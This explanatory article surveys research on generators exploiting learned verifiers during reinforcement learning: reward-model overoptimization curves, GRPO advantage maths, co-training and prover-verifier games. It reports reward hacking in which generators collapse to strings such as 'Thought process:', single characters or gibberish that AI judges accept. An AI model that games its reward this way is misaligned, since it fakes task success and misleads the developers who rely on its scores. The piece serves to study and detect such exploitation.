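# Can a generator exploit the errors of a learned verifier during adversarial training, and how is exploitation detected?

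## Generators, learned verifiers and the training loop

A learned verifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether another model's output is correct. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write outputs like those that received high rewards. The model being trained is called the generator, or in some papers the policy or the prover. When the reward comes from a learned verifier, the generator learns to write outputs that the verifier accepts, which can include wrong ones because learned verifiers make mistakes. Developers who train models on tasks that no simple program can grade need to know whether training makes such wrong outputs more common and how to detect them.

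Many tasks need no learned verifier. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or run code against tests. These programs can also make mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a string comparison that rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2. But an open medical question has no answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out that a good answer to such a question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe at once. Doctors could grade the answers, but not as fast as a training run produces them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method described below, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so a single pass through the set would produce about nine million outputs.

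OpenAI researchers trained an early learned verifier for reasoning in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). They had a generator write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school maths problems, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers kept the one with the highest verifier score. This procedure is called best-of-n sampling, and it does not train the generator further. Accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall. The researchers suspected that a wider search finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

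### Forms of learned verifier

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on right-or-wrong labels, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to predict their choice. For example, if raters preferred the shorter of two summaries of a news article, the model learns to give that summary a higher score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied verifiers of this type in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. These verifiers return a score on a continuous scale instead of a right-or-wrong verdict.

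A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions and often no special training. Some judges receive a reference answer and only have to compare the response with it, for example by checking whether the response arrives at the key's value of 79.637. Others have to assess the response without a reference, for example by deciding whether a proof is valid. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, notes that developers can use a judge when no gold-standard answer exists.

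Step-by-step reward models, also called process reward models, score each line of the reasoning. In a five-line derivation with a sign error in line four, the first three lines should score well and the fourth badly.

A rubric judge decides whether a response meets each criterion in a weighted list. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for naming the likely causes and 2 for asking about medication. If the judge decides that a response meets only the first two criteria, the response earns 8 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.8.

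How often such judges err depends heavily on the model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its judgements on medical responses and 19.8% on science responses. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that costs more to run, did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. These percentages are shares of all judgements, since they add up to 100% with the wrongly rejected criteria and the agreements. Each judge must therefore have credited a higher share of the criteria that the panel rejected.

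### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and many of the experiments on verifier error use it or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a step into four stages. The generator samples a group of outputs for one prompt. The verifier scores each. The algorithm then converts the scores into advantages, numbers that express how much better or worse an output did than the rest of its group. Last, it adjusts the generator's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size. For output i with reward rᵢ, in a group whose rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of their spread), the advantage is

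$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Take a hard problem on which the generator samples eight answers, all wrong, and suppose the verifier accepts one of them. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 0.125 and their standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The accepted wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65, while each rejected answer gets about −0.38. (This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Software that divides by seven gives 2.47.)

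If the verifier accepts seven of the eight answers instead, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.38 and the rejected one has −2.65. The positive advantages add up to about 2.65 in both groups, but in the first group all of it goes to one wrong answer. Mroueh derives the general rule that when the verifier accepts a share p of the outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which grows as acceptance becomes rarer. So if the verifier wrongly accepts a single answer to a hard problem, that answer gets the largest reinforcement the group can give. In the second group, if the seven accepted answers are wrong and the eighth is correct, the correct answer takes the entire penalty.

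A group in which the verifier accepts every answer, or none, produces no learning signal because all the rewards are the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes such groups as silent. If the verifier accepts eight wrong answers in a group of eight, the generator gets no update to correct it. Two common variants are DAPO, which skips silent groups, and Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage of the lone accepted answer above would be reduced to 0.875. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts this reduction at nearly a factor of three for a group of eight.

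Developers often add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the trained generator has moved from a reference model, usually its own starting point:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}\right]$$

Here π(o) is the probability that the trained generator writes output o, and π_ref(o) is the probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average of log(π(o)/π_ref(o)) over outputs that the trained generator writes. If training leaves a generator that writes only half of its former outputs, each twice as often as before, every ratio is 2 and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. GRPO subtracts a multiple of the divergence from its objective (0.04 times the divergence in *DeepSeekMath*), which penalizes large departures from the reference model whether or not they are good.

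KL divergence can also measure how strongly best-of-n sampling selects. Gao and colleagues calculate it as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the 100 samples that Cobbe and colleagues use. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing methods by this number, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence for the same gain in score.

These calculations do not depend on whether an answer is correct. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO raises the generator's probability of success above that of the reference model, where "success" means a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including incorrect answers.

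### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier score is the reward that training maximises, which many papers call the proxy reward. True correctness is whether the output does what the task intends, regardless of that score. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formalises true correctness as the reward from a hypothetical perfect verifier. In practice, such a verifier is often impossible to build or would take too many resources to run.

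A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, so a verifier that accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers has a rate of 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The designer partly decides what counts as wrong. For example, a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. Accepting it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct answers. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by final answer alone and acknowledged that some flawed solutions were marked as correct in their training data.

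Exploitation means that the generator learns, through training, to produce false positives more often. Best-of-n sampling can select a false positive, as in the experiment with more than 400 solutions, but the generator learns nothing from it. A high error rate is also not exploitation if the generator's wrong outputs pass the verifier no more often at the end of training than at the start. Reward hacking is the wider term for raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. It includes cases in which the verifier judges correctly. For example, a generator with access to the test files may overwrite them, or a rubric may omit something important, so that a judge who applies it faithfully still rewards a worse response.

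Verifier errors also differ in their causes, and much of the disagreement in the literature stems from this difference. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or output except whether the output is correct. Researchers usually simulate such errors by flipping the verdict with a fixed probability. A systematic error depends on other features of the prompt or output. For example, the verifier may accept any answer close to the right one, or any answer that contains a certain word.

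In the group of eight, random and systematic errors both give the wrongly accepted answer an advantage of 2.65, but their effects differ over many steps. Under random errors, the same answer will probably be rejected the next time the generator writes it, and all wrong answers have the same average reward, so the generator has no feature to learn. If a particular word triggers acceptance, training reinforces outputs containing it at every step, and the word becomes more common. Egashira and colleagues add that random errors keep constant rates throughout training, whereas systematic errors can become more or less frequent as the generator learns to trigger or avoid them. A false-positive rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate at the end.

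A generator can exploit only some of a verifier's systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive "exploitable" only if the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong entry in an answer key is systematic, but it affects only one question, so the generator cannot exploit it on other questions by changing how it writes. Training also cannot reinforce a trigger that never appears in the sampled outputs, because that trigger never receives an advantage.

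### Three kinds of loop

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier stays fixed while the generator trains against it. As the generator's outputs change, the verifier scores text that is less and less like the examples it was trained on.

Developers can instead retrain the verifier on the generator's new outputs, which is called co-training. *DeepSeekMath* describes one version, motivated by the concern that an old reward model may not be sufficient to supervise an improved generator. The researchers built new training sets for the reward model from the generator's current samples, mixed in 10% of the older data, and continued to train the generator against the updated model. Retraining needs correctness labels or preferences, and a loop that gets them from people or an answer key differs a good deal from one that gets them from another fallible model.

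One model can also act as both generator and verifier, by scoring its own answers or taking a vote among them. If five of eight samples give 12 and three give 15, the vote rewards 12, whatever the correct answer is. Gupta and Joshi observe that there is no independent source to check such a reward against, so if the model consistently makes a mistake, it also consistently rewards it.

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for two different situations. In some experiments, the generator's explicit task is to fool the verifier, as in certain prover-verifier games, where a model in the deceptive role is rewarded when the verifier accepts its wrong answers. In others, the generator only maximises the verifier's score, which puts pressure on the verifier as a by-product. Gao and colleagues reserved the term for a generator that actively manipulates its reward model, and in 2022 they thought their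 own models were too weak to do that. Cobbe and colleagues used "adversarial solutions" for solutions that came only from sampling and selection. A rising false-positive rate alone therefore does not show whether the generator had a strategy for deceiving the verifier.

Researchers hold three views on how verifier errors affect these training loops. The first is that a generator trained long enough against a fixed verifier eventually exploits it, so the verifier's score keeps rising after true correctness starts to fall. The second is that a verifier becomes reliable if developers keep retraining it against the generator, because each false positive the generator finds becomes a training example. The third, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate", is that most verifier errors do little harm, because errors the generator cannot learn to trigger slow its progress without changing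 the performance it eventually reaches.

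## The view that a fixed verifier ends up exploited

The argument for the first view starts with selection, before any training takes place. Suppose a verifier's score for an output equals the output's true quality plus an error, and that these errors average out to zero across all outputs. An output can score near the top by being good, by having a large positive error, or both, so the highest scores tend to overstate the quality of the outputs that receive them.

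Gao and colleagues express this as a formula. Let X be true quality and Z an independent error, both following bell curves with an average of zero. An output with score s then has an expected true quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an output that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above is only 3 points better. The score therefore overstates quality by more as selection gets stricter. But true quality also keeps rising, at half the rate of the score, so selecting on independent noise wastes effort without making outputs worse.

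True quality falls only if the verifier's errors become more favourable as outputs become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the verifier's training data, the verifier learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the score keeps rising after extra length stops helping.

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, a wrong output can tie with a correct one but never outscore it, so the argument is slightly different and depends on how hard the question is. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. On a question that the generator answers correctly 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 24% of outputs, and about 17% of those are wrong. On a question that the generator answers correctly 1% of the time, it accepts about 6% of outputs, and about 83% of those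 are wrong. Most of the reinforcement on the hardest questions would therefore go to wrong answers. If those answers share a feature that the generator can reproduce, training can lead it to produce that feature on other questions too.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring true quality throughout optimisation would require human labels at every stage, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, labelling the higher-scoring output in each pair as better. They trained verifiers of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, reserving a tenth for validation. They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each verifier, using either best-of-n sampling or the reinforcement-learning method PPO. As optimisation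 continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the verifier score kept rising.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the verifier's top answer was "A sponge", which the verifier scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was a description of a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which the verifier scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures departure from one particular model's scores. Results for single prompts are also much more erratic than the averages over many prompts, to which the researchers fitted their formulas.

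The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, d = √KL, as the measure of how far optimisation has gone:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting generator, and α and β are fitted separately for each method and verifier. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which true quality improves, and β sets how quickly that rate falls with distance. Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to the two kinds of error above. Independent noise makes α smaller than the slope of the verifier's own score. They attribute β mostly to outputs outside the range of the verifier's training data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They ran no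 such test of the reinforcement-learning formula, and they doubt that it holds close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n sampling with 64 samples, the divergence is log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural), and its square root, d, is about 1.78. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, round values chosen for illustration, the curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = α/(2β) = 2. That is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples, and the gain there is α²/(4β) = 0.6.

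| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.593 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.572 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.397 |

The curve is flat near its top, so with these coefficients, a developer who drew 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose less than 5% of the gain. The true score would return to its starting value at about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, by the same calculation, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

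Larger verifiers moved the peak outwards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the verifier grew, under both methods, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. If β in the example drops from 0.15 to 0.10 and α stays the same, the peak moves from 147 samples to about 22,000, and the gain there rises from 0.6 to 0.9. More preference data also helped, though verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved the true score, but training on the same ones four times instead of once made no difference.

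The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the true score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues liken its effect to stopping early. At equal divergence, the penalty raised the verifier's score, which widened the gap between that score and the true score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A generator five times as large gained less from optimisation, since it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between verifier score and gold score was almost the same. This suggests that a more capable generator does not exploit a verifier sooner, although two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

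### What the amount of preference data allows

Gao and colleagues found no tidy law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, everything known about quality comes from M comparisons. These involve at most 2M outputs, of which only a share p is relevant to any given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other output, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. The best that any procedure can do is find the top output among roughly 2pM candidates. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from doing so grows only with the square root of a logarithm. A limit of K on the KL divergence caps the gain in a similar way, and the two caps together give

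$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second cap is 3.9σ, and increasing the divergence budget beyond 7.6 nats (about 5,400 samples in best-of-n) does not raise it. With a million comparisons, the cap rises only to 4.45σ. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because a real verifier generalises from the outputs it has seen to similar ones, and p accounts for this only roughly.

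Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and verifiers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each verifier, they drew up to 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest verifier, the proposed law, a straight line in √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57% for a line in M. The difference between the proposed law and the line in log M was statistically significant for the two larger verifiers but not for the smallest. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preference labels.

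Gao and colleagues described how the true score varies with divergence for a given verifier, whereas Aouad and colleagues tie the sensible divergence budget to the amount of data used to train the verifier, and the budget grows only with the logarithm of that amount. Their theory also departs from the earlier work by predicting that the true score reaches a ceiling and does not fall. In their proof, the verifier gives each output the score that the comparisons justify on average, and optimising such a verifier can never lower expected quality, however far the optimisation goes. The true score can fall only if the verifier is confidently wrong about outputs unlike those it was trained on.

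Their experiments selected or reweighted outputs that a fixed generator had already written. Reinforcement learning can shift the outputs further because each update changes what the generator writes next, so a kind of output that starts as one in a thousand can come to make up nearly all of them.

### Collapses in reinforcement learning

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, discovered when a training run failed. The verifier was a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The generator had stopped answering and was writing only the opening words of an answer, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting despite having the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report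 that 94.26% of the outputs in this experiment had become "Thought Process:".

Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings to a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time. GPT-4o accepted it 28.9% of the time, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. On a set of maths problems, a verifier trained specially for this kind of task accepted a single space 66.8% of the time.

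A 67% acceptance rate is enough to explain the collapse. If the judge accepts the generator's real attempts at a question half the time, two words that it accepts two-thirds of the time earn a higher average reward. Recovery is then difficult, because once all the outputs in a group are the same two words, a consistent judge accepts all of them or none, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

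The 7-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" only 11.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that larger verifiers take longer to exploit, but this result therefore does not apply to prompted judges. Their verifiers differed in size but learned the same task from the same kind of data, while a prompted judge may never have been trained on an empty answer labelled as wrong.

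Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared several verifiers in the same set-up and tracked whether the generator's answers were actually correct during training. They first examined rule-based checkers, which use hand-written rules to compare a final answer with the key. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when stronger models had written the answers. Huang and colleagues therefore added a learned verifier to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with GRPO and, at each checkpoint, had GPT-4o grade its responses to 1,000 training questions. GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with human annotators' grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

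With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second opinion, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks reached 57.3%, against 55.0% with rules alone, and the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. The researchers then fine-tuned that model to verify answers better. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But when it was used in training, the reward jumped away from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 iterations, those grades later fell steeply, and accuracy collapsed. The generator had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

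A third verifier, xVerify-3B, was not exploited. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. It gives its verdict directly, while the fine-tuned model first writes out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that write out their reasoning were generally easier to fool, and they suggest that the reasoning gives misleading text more opportunities to affect the verdict. But the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model also writes out its reasoning, and no exploitation appeared when that model supplied the reward. It accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of tests, close to the 29.5% of its fine-tuned version, and accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find these flaws, but that doesn't explain how the same generator found similar ones in the fine-tuned version.

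The rates in such tests also depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols 0.4% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues, using different questions and instructions, found that the same model accepted a lone colon about 49% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, so that it includes only the response and the reference answer, greatly reduces the problem.

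In both of these experiments the verifier had an answer key. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied a step-level reward model that had no answer key. Developers usually combine such a model's line-by-line scores into one reward by taking their minimum or their product. With either method, a single misjudged line can change the reward a lot. The product also favours short solutions, because ten lines that score 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, less than a single line that scores 0.90. The paper found that the product tracked correctness fairly well on a standard set of maths problems but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

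Training generators of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with a step-level model's score as the reward, instead of the answer check, raised that score but left the share of correct answers flat. Gupta and Joshi report a worse outcome for the smaller generator, whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. Agrawal and colleagues had better results when they kept the answer check as the main reward and used the step-level model only for groups in which every answer was wrong.

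### Whether ordinary training reaches the peak

A defender of fixed verifiers can accept all of this and reply that developers stop training in time. Some of the evidence supports that reply. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n is shallow near its peak, so a moderate overshoot reduces performance only slightly. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the run that collapsed had an earlier checkpoint with 55.6% accuracy, slightly better than with rules alone, and two of their learned verifiers showed no exploitation. Collapse can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a generator on maths problems against an accept-or-reject judge in ten runs with different random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed. If verifiers are good and training is short, most developers may stop before performance peaks.

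Developers can't locate the peak from the verifier's score alone, because the score rises both before and after it, and Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that described well how the score changes. They located the peak with a gold model, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o and an answer key. Developers also can't rely on the location found in another experiment, because it changes with the size of the verifier and the amount of data it was trained on. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't reliably show whether a verifier will be exploited, since the verifier that collapsed was more accurate than the one it was fine-tuned from. Some collapses are obvious from a few outputs, such as when they all say "Thought process:", but a generator that learns to write plausible but wrong proofs would leave no such sign.

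The claim that a generator that trains "hard enough" will exploit a fixed verifier is also hard to refute, because a run without exploitation may have been too short. The xVerify run shows that one 7-billion-parameter generator did not exploit one verifier in one experiment. To learn whether a longer run or a stronger generator would exploit it, a developer has to keep collecting true labels during training. Huang and colleagues could do this easily because every question had a reference answer. On tasks without reference answers, the labels have to come from experts or from another model that makes its own mistakes.

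## The view that training the verifier against the generator makes it reliable

Supporters of co-training accept that a generator can find flaws in a fixed verifier, and they propose using those flaws to improve the verifier. Once someone has labelled a false positive as wrong, the verifier can train on it, and the generator has to find a different flaw. If this continues long enough, the verifier should have no flaws left that the generator can find. The theory behind this expectation comes from two older lines of research, on generating images and on checking mathematical claims.

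### Generative adversarial networks and interactive proofs

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator and a learned judge train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Their generator turns random noise into images. The judge, or discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The researchers compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, whose competition improves both until nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine money. Both networks train on the same quantity, which the discriminator D maximises and the generator G minimises:

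$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image a probability of being real equal to p_data/(p_data + p_gen), where p_data and p_gen are how often the image occurs in the real data and in the generator's output. An image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's output converges to the real data if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's updates are small enough. The discriminator then gives every image a probability of 0.5. Co-training is supposed to produce a verifier that developers can rely on, but if it succeeds perfectly, the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones.

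Interactive proofs, which complexity theorists introduced in 1985, describe a reliable judge. A verifier with limited computing power has to check claims made by a powerful prover that it cannot trust. Suppose the prover claims that 8,633 is not prime. It sends the number 89, and the verifier confirms the claim by dividing 8,633 by 89 and getting exactly 97. If the prover claims that 8,641 is not prime, no message will pass the same check, because 8,641 is prime.

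*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition, which allows for some error. Completeness means that the prover can get every true claim accepted with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it faces. The sum ε_c + ε_s must be less than 1.

Soundness is a much stronger property than a low false-positive rate because it covers every possible generator, while the rate describes only one generator's outputs. A judge that rarely accepts a wrong answer from a genuine attempt may still accept the response "Thought process:" two-thirds of the time.

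### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked whether neural networks could learn a sound and complete way of checking claims by training against each other. Each round has a yes-or-no question x with a correct answer y. The generator (their "prover") sends a message z about the question, and the verifier then assigns a probability to each answer. Training rewards the verifier for the correct answer and the generator for a "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. Written as losses, which training minimises, the incentives are

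$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)]$$

Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If "yes" is correct, both models have a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If "no" is correct, the generator's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. Raising the probability of "yes" therefore lowers both losses when "yes" is correct, which favours completeness. When "no" is correct, it lowers the generator's loss but raises the verifier's, which favours soundness. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the verifier can finish training with zero loss and still separate true claims from false ones.

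### Why the order of moves matters

In this game, a strategy is a complete set of network weights, and the stable outcomes depend on the order in which the players choose. If both choose at once, a stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy alone. If one player leads and the other responds as well as it can, a stable outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the strategy that minimizes its own loss given that response. Anil and colleagues also varied when the players receive the question, which gives eight orders of play.

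| Order of play | Failure at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier, generator, question | None |
| Verifier, question, generator | None |
| Both at once, question | Coordination problem |
| Generator, verifier, question | Flood-the-zone |
| Generator, question, verifier | Trivial verifier |
| Question, both at once | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, generator | Trivial verifier |
| Question, generator, verifier | Trivial verifier |

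The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier's weights are chosen after the question is known, because the weights can then be set to give the correct answer to that one question whatever the message says. Its loss is zero, but it has not learned to check anything. A verifier that memorises the answers to a small training set fails in much the same way.

When the generator commits first, its best strategy is to send noise, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone" after a disinformation tactic. Suppose the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". If the generator's messages differ between true and false claims, the verifier can use the difference to answer "no" to every false claim with certainty, which makes the generator's loss infinite. If the messages contain no information, the verifier can only guess, and the generator's loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

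If the generator and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, but not the only one. Another is for the verifier to ignore all messages and the generator to send meaningless ones, since neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. In this coordination problem, the theory does not determine which equilibrium training will reach.

The argument for letting the verifier commit first is that any flaw in its rule raises its loss. If some message can get a false claim accepted, the generator's best response includes that message, and the verifier's loss rises. If no message can get some true claim accepted, the verifier's loss rises on that claim. A sound and complete rule has zero loss, because the generator's best response is to send valid proofs of true claims, and no message can get a false claim accepted. A verifier that takes the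 generator's response into account therefore chooses such a rule.

This works only if the verifier can represent such a rule, which Anil and colleagues assume. A simple division can confirm that a number is not prime, but for an open medical question, there may be no message that lets a weaker model confirm the answer.

In ordinary training against a fixed verifier, the verifier also comes first, because developers freeze it before they train the generator. But they fit it to existing examples rather than to the generator's best response, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

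### Results on two small problems

Anil and colleagues first analysed a problem simple enough for a proof. The generator sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and the verifier has to name the bit from the generator's message alone. Training rewards the generator whenever the verifier names 1. The generator cannot send "1" when the bit is 0, or "0" when it is 1, but it can always send several other messages. The message "1" therefore reliably shows that the bit is 1. They prove that if both models follow ordinary gradient descent, the generator learns to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier learns to name 1 only when it receives that message. If the generator instead moves first and anticipates the verifier's reaction, gradient descent ends in uninformative messages.

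The second problem, FindThePlus, uses 10-by-10-pixel images that each contain one plus sign, either red or blue. Training rewards the generator when the verifier answers "blue". The verifier can process only part of the image and uses the generator's message, a list of 32 numbers, to decide which part. After training, the messages pointed to the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, they pointed to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

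High accuracy during training would not prove that the verifier checks claims. It might instead rely on a quirk of the generator's messages, such as a slightly different pattern for false claims, and would then fail against a generator without that quirk. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They trained the generator against it for another 500 steps, and separately optimised the message directly, without the generator, to maximise the verifier's confidence in "yes". For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a verifier that had trained with a purely helpful generator.

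Both verifiers accepted every true claim. The verifier from the game rejected every false claim in three of the four tests, and 99% in the fourth, in which the researchers optimised messages directly on the image problem. The verifier that had trained with a helpful generator rejected none in any test. (The tables in the paper call these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. They must be the share of false claims rejected, which the text of the paper calls specificity.)

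These results show that the game can produce a nearly sound verifier, but not that it does so reliably. On the image problem, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues reported results from the best of four runs, using the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages. A developer would need the same attack to choose a checkpoint. The attack was also unusually thorough because the messages were lists of numbers, which an optimiser can adjust in tiny steps, unlike the words of a written answer. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that there may be false proofs that are hard to find.

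### Longer exchanges and imperfect verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day extend the game to several rounds of messages and to more than one generator or verifier. With a single message, the verifier can check claims with short proofs, such as the factor of 8,633. If it can also ask randomly chosen questions, it can in theory check a class of problems that most researchers believe is much larger.

They also show that the result about verifiers that commit first depends on perfect soundness. If the verifier can randomise and sometimes make mistakes, an equilibrium may be unsound, and a valid protocol may not be an equilibrium. This happens because the verifier minimises its average loss. In their counterexample, one true claim is much more common than the others, so the verifier does best on average by accepting almost everything, including most false claims.

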